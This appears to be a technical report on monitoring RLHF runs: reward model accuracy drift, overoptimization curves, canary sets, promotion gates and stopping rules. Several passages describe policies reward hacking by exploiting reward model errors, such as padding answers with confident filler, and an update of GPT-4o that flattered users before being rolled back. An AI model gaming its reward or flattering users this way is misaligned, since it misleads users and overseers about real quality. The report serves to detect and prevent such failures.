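# Canary evaluation, promotion gates and stopping rules for training against a reward model

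## Reward models, canary sets, gates and stopping rules: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses in pairs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give each response a score. The language model, called the policy during training, then learns to write responses that score higher. This saves labour because a reward model can score far more text than people could read. However, the reward model learned from a limited collection of responses, and training moves the policy's responses away from that collection, so the scores tend to become less reliable as the run goes on.

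Engineers can guard against this with a canary set, a small test set that they keep out of training and run repeatedly to get early warning of failure. They then apply two kinds of rule to the results. A promotion gate lists the conditions that a newly saved version of the policy must meet before it replaces the version in use. A stopping rule states the condition for ending training. Engineers set both before seeing any results so that they are less likely to explain away a bad one.

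### From human comparisons to a score

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy, and note that developers usually repeat these steps. In an early test case, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered several summaries of each of a set of Reddit posts and asked paid labelers which of two summaries was better. They released about 64,800 comparisons. Even careful people often disagree on this task. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

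A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects comparisons to scores. If the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. During training, the reward model scores both responses in a pair, the formula converts the scores into a probability for the response the human chose, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when the other leads by one point.

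Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, that the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each prediction the same, so the proxy score (the score from the reward model used in training) has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Because the zero is arbitrary, a gate condition such as "proxy score above 4" loses its meaning as soon as engineers retrain the reward model.

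Reward model accuracy is easier to compare across models. It is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the trusted label prefers. Guessing yields 50%, and errors in the labels can keep even a flawless reward model below 100%. If each pair had a right answer and Stiennon's researchers made independent random mistakes, agreement of 73% would mean that each researcher was right about 84% of the time. A flawless reward model would then also reach only about 84% against one researcher's labels. Accuracy also ignores margins, so a pair ranked correctly by a hundredth of a point counts as much as one ranked correctly by three points. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it grades a learned model against data that only partly captures what people want.

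### The policy update and the KL penalty

The reinforcement learning stage runs without human involvement. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and the learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning. They observed that developers can keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy and train a new reward model on them. Yet most of their own comparisons came from models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the reward model was trained on relatively little of the kind of text it later had to score.

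The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and q(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to it. The policy then trains on

reward = proxy score − β × (log p(y) − log q(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the difference in logarithms is 2.3. With β at 0.05, the response loses about 0.12 points.

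The average of that difference over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response. People often call it a distance, though Lambert notes in *Regularization* that it lacks the formal properties of one. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

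The strength of the KL penalty, β, is a matter of judgement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes two options, keeping β constant or adjusting it during the run to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives the rule for adjusting β, which works out to a change of at most 2% per update. Lambert also reports that some 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. Agent training often uses rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to exploitation than learned reward models.

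Practitioners watch the KL curve, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A small value is much weaker evidence that training is going well. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a counterexample with three worthless responses that are equally likely at the start, one of which the reward model wrongly awards a point. A policy that moves 0.280 nats from the start can give the overrated response 15% of the time, down from 33%, while one that moves only 0.013 nats can give it 40% of the time. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but the damage depends on where the reward model's mistakes lie.

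### Overoptimization and overfitting

True quality is what the proxy score is meant to estimate, as measured by people or a trusted independent evaluation. Wahi treats it as an idealization and asks every study to state what its independent evaluation measures. Stiennon and colleagues used the share of summaries that people preferred to the human-written reference. They found that some of the policy's advantage came from writing longer summaries, and controlling for length cut the preference by about 5%. Casper and colleagues describe a more basic problem with the labels. A reward model learns from them what people approve of, which is not always what is good, and a policy can exploit the difference.

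Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising proxy score still brings rising true quality. Wahi shows the mechanism in an exact calculation over five invented outputs, with no language model involved. The best output has a true quality of 0.90 and a proxy score of 0.80. Two rare, poor outputs have true qualities of 0.40 and 0.10, but the proxy scores them at 0.92 and 1.00. Under a KL penalty the ideal end point of training has a known form: multiply each output's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A weaker penalty thus means harder optimization, and Wahi's numbers give these averages:

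| | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| β about 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The two overrated outputs make up 4% of what the starting model produces and 80% of what the last policy produces. An error too rare to matter much in a test of the reward model now affects most of the policy's outputs. Experiments with real language models have measured curves of the same general shape, but not every run produces it. In a second version of the calculation, Wahi puts the scoring error on the output that is already the most common, and true quality falls from the start, so the best checkpoint is the starting model.

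Overfitting is a different failure, and its remedy does not carry over. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu et al., 2018) shows a typical case in which a large language model is trained on a small dataset. The loss on the training data keeps falling, but the loss on held-out data starts to rise at the sixteenth pass. By then the model has begun to memorize its examples. The loss remains a sound measure throughout, so fresh examples are enough to expose the problem.

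Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that during overoptimization the policy does improve at what the reward model measures, but the measure becomes unreliable. The proxy score can keep rising even on prompts the policy never trained on, because a trick such as writing in a longer and more confident style also works on new prompts. Scoring answers to held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore miss overoptimization, so a canary set needs judgments from a source other than that reward model.

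Reward hacking, a related term, is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, such as repeating rare words that happen to score well. It can be present from the first step and can leave true quality flat, so a run may contain reward hacking without the rise and fall in true quality seen in overoptimization.

### Several meanings of "canary"

The word "canary" comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them sooner than it overcame people. Machine learning and software engineering use it for several practices that have little else in common.

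In this report, a canary is a test item in a set that engineers run at intervals during training. Its value depends on staying out of the training data. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running large web services, uses the word for a partial, time-limited release, in which a small share of users gets the new version and engineers compare it with the old one. If the new version fails on 20% of requests and only 5% of traffic reaches it, the overall error rate is 1%. A canary release involves real users, whereas engineers can run a canary set before any user sees the model.

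In privacy research, a canary is a secret that researchers plant in the training data. Carlini and colleagues inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and then compared the probability the trained model gave it with the probabilities of the same sentence containing other numbers. The planted sentence was the most probable, so the model had memorized it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the method to fine-tuning, with a measure called exposure, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate secrets minus the base-2 logarithm of the true secret's rank. For a nine-digit number, the maximum exposure is about 30 bits. Benchmark authors use "canary" in yet another sense, for a unique marker that they put in their test files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces this use to the BIG-bench project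 in 2022.

Wahi also describes canaries that test the integrity of an evaluation. Each is an item with a deliberately wrong reference answer, so a system that "passes" it may have had access to the answer key. Such items could be used alongside a canary set, but Wahi advises keeping their results out of the main quality score and investigating any pass. A pass does not prove cheating, because coincidence or a bug in the evaluator can also cause one.

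### One turn of the loop

Suppose engineers save a checkpoint, a stored copy of the policy, every 100 steps. The incumbent, the checkpoint now in use, comes from step 300, and the candidate to replace it comes from step 400. The canary set contains anchor pairs, which stay the same for the whole run, and fresh pairs, which the engineers build from the candidate's responses and have people label. The reward model scores both kinds. If its weights have not changed since the last check, it will score the anchor pairs exactly as before, so any new loss of accuracy can appear only in the fresh pairs. Raters also compare the candidate's responses with the incumbent's.

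At step 400 in this invented run, the proxy score is up, accuracy on fresh pairs holds at 74%, and the raters are evenly split. The candidate fails a gate that requires a clear improvement, so the incumbent stays. Training continues because nothing suggests that the run is in trouble. At step 500 the raters clearly prefer the new checkpoint, and the engineers promote it. By step 700 the proxy score is the highest yet, but accuracy on fresh pairs has dropped to 60% and the raters prefer the checkpoint from step 500. The stopping rule applies, so the engineers halt the run and revert, which means restoring the earlier checkpoint, either to release it or to train onward from it.

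Promoting, continuing and halting are separate decisions because mistakes in them do different amounts of harm. A wrong promotion puts a worse model into use and makes it the standard the next candidate has to beat. Lambert recounts that OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that validated nearly anything users told it, and rolled it back on April 28. Offline benchmarks had looked good and users in live tests had preferred the update. Expert testers had felt that something was off, but no deployment test tracked flattery. Turning down a good candidate usually does less harm, since the incumbent still works and another candidate will follow in 100 steps, so it makes sense for a gate to require strong evidence before promotion.

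A training run continues unless someone stops it, and the resulting waste is easy to overlook. A failing run keeps using computing time on a policy that is getting worse, although the earlier checkpoints survive. Waiting for the proxy score to level off is a poor safeguard because, as Wahi warns, true quality may start to fall while the proxy score is still improving. Wahi concludes that a defensible stopping rule needs protected evidence of quality.

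Halting on a false alarm interrupts a healthy run. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint also discards whatever the policy has properly learned since then, and it does not fix the reward model's faults. Google found with its own services that overly strict limits flag good releases, that loose ones let bad releases through, and that operators may start to ignore or switch off a canary that raises too many false alarms. That experience comes from web servers, where failed requests are easy to count. Response quality is harder to judge, so the problem is probably worse in RLHF.

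No published standard covers all of this. According to Lambert's *Training Overview*, training recipes still vary widely between developers, and the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of theirs. Anyone building a training loop with these checks has to draw on experiments on overoptimization, statistics, and the practices of software release teams. A method may have good evidence in its own setting but none in this one. For instance, a limit on error rates that works for a web service is only a proposal when applied to language model checkpoints.

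## How a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy trains

A frozen reward model always scores the anchor pairs the same way, so any loss of accuracy during a run shows up only on fresh pairs. If engineers retrain the reward model during the run, its weights change, so it can also start to misrank pairs that it used to rank correctly. Steady accuracy on the anchor pairs is therefore a good sign only if the reward model has been retrained.

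### Why a frozen reward model makes more mistakes

Suppose a frozen reward model ranks 80% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 40% of pairs in which one response pads a thin answer with confident filler. At the start, 5% of the policy's pairs contain padding, and overall accuracy is 78%. If training raises that share to half, accuracy falls to 60%. It falls because the mix of responses has changed. The reward model is as accurate as before on each kind of pair, and people still want the same things. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

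The training algorithm itself causes this shift, whereas in most uses of machine learning such shifts happen by accident. The policy moves towards responses that score well, including those the reward model overrates. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how the reward model learns from the starting model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, and so becomes unreliable in the high range that the policy reaches later.

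Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's responses may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. A reward model of limited capacity can be accurate on some responses only by being less accurate on others, and training favours the responses that are most common in its data. Even with unlimited comparisons from the starting model, training would produce the best trade-off for that model's responses, which is generally the wrong one for the policy later in the run. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, which seems safe.

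They illustrate it with a toy task in which a "response" is a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a tiny network with four hidden units. Accuracy on pairs drawn from the current policy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose for a while and then dropped. (Their remedy reweights the old comparisons to suit the new policy.)

The evidence from language models is less direct. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models’ Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that reward model accuracy drops on unfamiliar prompts and drops more on unfamiliar responses. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which typically keeps drawing on the same pool of prompts but changes the responses.

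*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models' judgments with people's on text written by policies. The study used models built from LLaMa2-7B and questions from StackExchange, and the reward models did well on test pairs from several parts of the data. Two policies of different quality then answered 1,000 instructions, and annotators picked the better answer without knowing which policy had written it. But the best reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 40% of the pairs (the abstract gives 35%). Neither policy had yet gone through reinforcement learning, which means much of the disagreement existed before any drift. Removing the instructions that caused disagreement improved the trained policy.

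Some of that 40% is probably not due to the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the better of two responses 88% of the time when its true score is two points higher, but only 62% of the time when it is half a point higher. If the policy's responses became more alike, so that the typical gap shrank from two points to half a point, even a perfect reward model's accuracy against single human labels would fall from 88% to 62%. Policies often lose variety during training, so a drop in accuracy on fresh pairs is hard to interpret without checking how often people agree with one another on those same pairs.

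### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold model

Measuring true quality throughout a training run with human raters is expensive, because a curve needs many points and each point needs many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

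They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for RLHF, and separately with best-of-n sampling, which samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but its output still moves further from the starting model's as n grows. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

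With both methods the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R for the gold score, set to zero at the start. The researchers found that these curves fit:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The logarithm is natural. The coefficients a and b are positive, depend on the proxy, and are estimated separately for each method. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They picked the formula for reinforcement learning by trying several, and they note that it probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

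### Where the curves peak

At the peak, a small increase in d no longer changes R, so the derivative is zero. For best-of-n, R = a d − b d², and the derivative is a − 2b d. The peak is at

d = a/(2b)

with a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, R = a d − b d log d, and the derivative is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

Putting that value of log d back into the formula leaves a height of b d.

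If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) = e² = 7.39. The KL divergence there is d², or about 55 nats. The peak score is 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one, so this is about one and a half standard deviations above the starting model.

The top of this curve is very flat. The gold score is already 1.42 at 30 nats and still 1.40 at 100 nats. Someone measuring quality with a few hundred human judgements could not tell these checkpoints apart, so a run can be well past its best point before the decline is visible. The gold score eventually falls back to zero at about 403 nats, where all the improvement from training is lost.

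The position of the peak is also extremely sensitive to b, because the ratio a/b sits inside an exponential. Here is what happens if b is a quarter higher or lower:

| b (with a = 0.6) | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.06 | 16 nats | 1.01 |
| 0.20 | 7.39 | 55 nats | 1.48 |
| 0.15 | 20.1 | 403 nats | 3.01 |

A KL cap set at the predicted peak is only as accurate as the estimate of b. Estimating b for a real run requires measuring true quality at several values of KL, ideally including some past the peak.

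### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues tie the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed. Responses with high proxy scores are then partly lucky. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true score, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of true score on average. The expected true score still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise cannot explain curves that come back down. They attribute most of the b term to responses outside the distribution the proxy learned from, which is the covariate shift of the padding example.

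In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit every size of proxy reward model, while *b* decreased smoothly as the models grew. By the peak formula, a larger reward model therefore gives a later and higher peak.

The amount of data also mattered, though its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons always helped. Making four passes over the same data left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

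Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and had less to gain, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty made the run settle sooner, with much the same effect as stopping it early. This suggests that the KL penalty, though standard practice, improves quality no more than a well-timed stop would. According to the paper, the result may depend heavily on the training settings. Its other reinforcement learning experiments used no KL penalty.

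KL divergence is also a poor unit for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one doesn't carry over to the other. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The experiment differs from training on human labels in three ways. The gold model gave perfectly consistent answers, which people do not. It belonged to the same family as the proxies, so they may have shared blind spots. Its scores were also correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the gap between what raters approve of and what is actually good. The rise and fall in gold score is well supported, but these differences are a reason not to copy a particular value of a or b into a run with human raters.

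### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Overoptimization still occurs in training methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and the trained policy implies a reward of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They had GPT-4 judge the summaries against human-written ones.

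Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. However, a parabola in d, which is the best-of-n formula with a constant added, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall is therefore a robust finding, but the logarithm in the formula is much less certain. This matters because the logarithm makes the predicted peak so sensitive to b.

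Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gold score grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They reason from the fact that the best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons contain at most 2M responses and carry information only about those, so even perfect use of the data cannot beat picking the best of them. A KL budget of K nats also limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of these two limits applies, so the sensible KL budget grows in step with log M.

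They tested the data half of this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to tell them apart, though the square-root rule fit the larger proxies better. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Under either logarithmic rule, extra labels bring small returns, since a hundred times as many comparisons supports only about 4.6 more nats of KL. The rule still held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. But they used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training, and reinforcement learning uses up KL so much faster that their KL budgets do not transfer to it directly.

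The obvious response is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels, and Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should raise the final gold score. If k rounds of retraining divide the distance d equally, and a and b stay the same throughout, the score rises by b d log k. The second round adds 0.69 b d, the third 0.41 b d and the fourth 0.29 b d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels. Overoptimization decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains tapered off after the third round. These results agree with the formula at least in direction.

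Wolf and colleagues also tested ways of handling the old comparisons. Keeping all of them worked far better than training each new reward model on only the latest round or on a fixed-size sample from every round. Forgetting could explain this, since a reward model trained only on recent responses has nothing to keep it accurate on earlier ones. But by the fourth round, keeping everything also means four times as much training data, which would help even if the reward model forgot nothing. The anchor pairs are therefore still needed to measure how much a retrained reward model forgets.

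### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

A canary set that tracks reward model accuracy is useful only if that accuracy is related to the quality of the trained policy. Several experiments cast doubt on this relationship. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions. They used many reward models of differing accuracy for each of three tasks: relevance, factuality and completeness. In all three, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies.

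The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The results were scored by three other reward models, not by people. Those models had accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, barely higher than the 69%, 77% and 70% of the most accurate reward models used for training. The researchers also varied accuracy by changing how long they trained the reward models, so accuracy and length of training changed together. And they measured accuracy at sorting single outputs into two classes rather than at ranking pairs.

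*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Suppose a reward model gives the three most common responses to a prompt scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order. Its accuracy on them is perfect, but the scores are so close that the policy barely moves. Training speed depends on the reward variance, meaning how widely the scores spread over the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes the minimum time about ten times longer, however accurate the ranking.

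In their main experiment, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and used each one to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Some of the comparisons in the data used the starting policy's own responses, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Another large reward model served as the ground truth.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
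|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The reward model in the bottom row does best on the public data and worst on the text it would have to score, so a team that tested only on the public pairs would have picked it. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this profile did poorly at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

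The researchers also built a reward model that ranked everything correctly but with very small gaps between scores. The policy trained more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to including the artificial model, and the researchers say that accuracy does not always correlate negatively. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy becomes more important as a run goes on. With an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

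The main evidence in favour of accuracy comes from an experiment with human judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which cheap measure of a reward model best predicts how much people will like the resulting policy. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. To check the benchmark, they used each of nine well-known reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the top-scoring response as the preferred one and drew another from the ranking as the rejected one. They then put the nine trained models and three unmodified ones on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

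Frick and colleagues found that plain accuracy on the human pairs predicted the outcome better than any of the more elaborate measures, with a correlation of 77%. Using each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 80%, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the outcome. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error. Training against the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest score.

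The correlation of 0.77 is based on only nine data points. If they were a random sample, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before naming the best. The design also favours accuracy. DPO received only a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt, so the size of the gap between their scores, and therefore reward variance, could not affect training. Because the reward model scored all the responses before training began, training also could not steer the policy towards new responses that the reward model would score wrongly, as PPO can. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

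This mostly resolves the conflict. Accuracy measures how well the reward model ranks responses, so it predicts well when the training method uses only the ranking. It predicts less well for PPO, which also responds to the size of the gaps between rewards and keeps generating new responses that the reward model may misjudge.

In one experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the ground truth for evaluating the other nine. A reward model's accuracy correlated with the resulting policy's performance at 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

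*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a harder benchmark, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Benchmark scores correlated closely with best-of-n results. They were also a useful signal for PPO, but PPO results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so it was not safe to simply choose the highest-scoring reward model.

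Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on responses from the model they were about to optimize did not consistently improve the prediction. Those responses came from the model before training, so the test could not capture drift, and the result doesn't rule out a benefit from fresh pairs during training. For PPO, the prediction did improve when the pairs set a very good response against a middling one. A policy produces more very good responses as it improves, so this finding is a reason to test the reward model on what the policy writes later in the run.

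All of these studies compare different reward models. A canary set tracks one reward model through one run, which avoids some of the problems with such comparisons because a frozen reward model's scale and family don't change during the run. If accuracy on fresh pairs clearly drops while human agreement on those pairs holds steady, that is good evidence that the reward signal is getting worse.

Steady accuracy is only weak evidence that the reward model is still reliable. Suppose 2% of the policy's responses contain a trick that the reward model badly overrates. About 8 of 200 fresh pairs will include one of these responses. If the reward model gets all 8 pairs wrong, its accuracy falls from 74% to about 71%. That drop is no larger than the ordinary sampling error for 200 pairs, so the evaluation could miss the trick while PPO makes it more common with every update.

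## Building a canary set

A test of overall accuracy can miss a trick that appears in 2% of responses, so a canary set needs more than one kind of item. Anchor pairs and fresh pairs measure the reward model's accuracy. Behaviour items count known failures, such as refusing harmless questions. Impossible items, which have deliberately wrong stored answers, help reveal leaked answers or a broken scorer.

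Engineers should draw the canary prompts from the run's own pool and set them aside before training starts. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, and results dropped significantly when a reward model's training prompts came from a different mix than the prompts used in reinforcement learning. A canary set built from public benchmark prompts could miss such a mismatch.

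### Anchor pairs

If the reward model is frozen, the anchor pairs test the scoring code. Engineers store every score at the start of the run, and the scores at each later check should match them apart from rounding. If they differ, something other than the policy has changed. Perhaps someone loaded the wrong weights, or the code started cutting off long responses. Comparing scores is better than comparing accuracy, because a bug can shift every score and still leave most pairs in the same order.

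*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a fault of this sort in a system that rewrites prompts automatically, without reinforcement learning. The system was revising the instructions of a language model that rated codebases from 1 to 5, and one revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring code could not read the resulting output and silently recorded a 3 for every codebase. The 3s were closer on average to the human ratings than the model's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken prompt. A few stored items would have exposed the fault, because all their scores would have become 3 at once.

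Retraining the reward model changes the anchor scores anyway, so the useful figure is how many pairs changed from right to wrong. Suppose that out of 500 anchor pairs, the new reward model misranks 40 that the old one ranked correctly, and correctly ranks 20 that the old one misranked. Accuracy has fallen by four percentage points. If the two models were equally good, the 60 changed pairs should split roughly 30 to 30, with a standard deviation of about 4 in each count, so a split of 40 to 20 is good evidence of forgetting. This is McNemar's test. Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would put the fall at only 1.5 standard errors, which is easy to dismiss as chance.

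### Fresh pairs, and why they get harder

Fresh pairs test the reward model on what the policy writes now. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of training its chat models, describes doing this at large scale. Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches. Before each round of tuning, it gathered new ones from the latest model, because reward model accuracy can degrade quickly without them. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set.

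Fresh checks are easy when the right answers are known in advance. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a learned reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small policy wrote during a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy had not learned to inflate it. This evidence is convincing for this run, but the run was short, and open-ended writing has no answer key.

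Accuracy on fresh pairs can fall as the policy's responses grow more alike, even if the reward model is no worse. Meta's labellers rated how strongly they preferred the better response in each pair, and *Llama 2* reports the helpfulness reward model's accuracy at each level of preference. The last two columns of the table below show invented shares of pairs at each level, early and late in a run.

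| Labellers' rating of the preferred response | Reward model accuracy | Share early | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 30% |

With these shares, overall accuracy drops from 67.9% to 62.7%, even though the reward model's accuracy in each row is unchanged. Meta's real data shifted in the same direction, as near-ties became more common when better versions of the model supplied the responses.

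Accuracy in the bottom row is close to 50% partly because no reward model could do much better. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people who must choose between two equally good responses pick at random, and a reward model can't predict random choices. Near-ties may also be common from the start. In the experiments of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), randomly chosen pairs of responses to the same prompt behaved much like pairs picked for being similar.

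One remedy is to pair each new response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt, such as one from the starting model. The pairs then don't get harder just because the policy has lost variety, but they do get easier as the policy improves. If the policy's lead over the reference grows from half a point to two points, even a perfect reward model's accuracy rises from 62% to 88%, and a gain of that size could hide damage to an imperfect one. Reference pairs therefore tend to miss such damage, while pairs of the policy's own responses tend to raise false alarms. A fall in accuracy on reference pairs indicates a problem, because either the reward model has got worse or the policy has slipped back towards the reference.

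Another remedy is to group the pairs by how clearly labellers preferred one response, then compare accuracy within each group. Engineers who want a single figure can weight the groups by their original shares. In the example above, this correctly gives 67.9% at both times. But the groups are small. With the late shares, 1,000 fresh pairs include only 100 in the top group.

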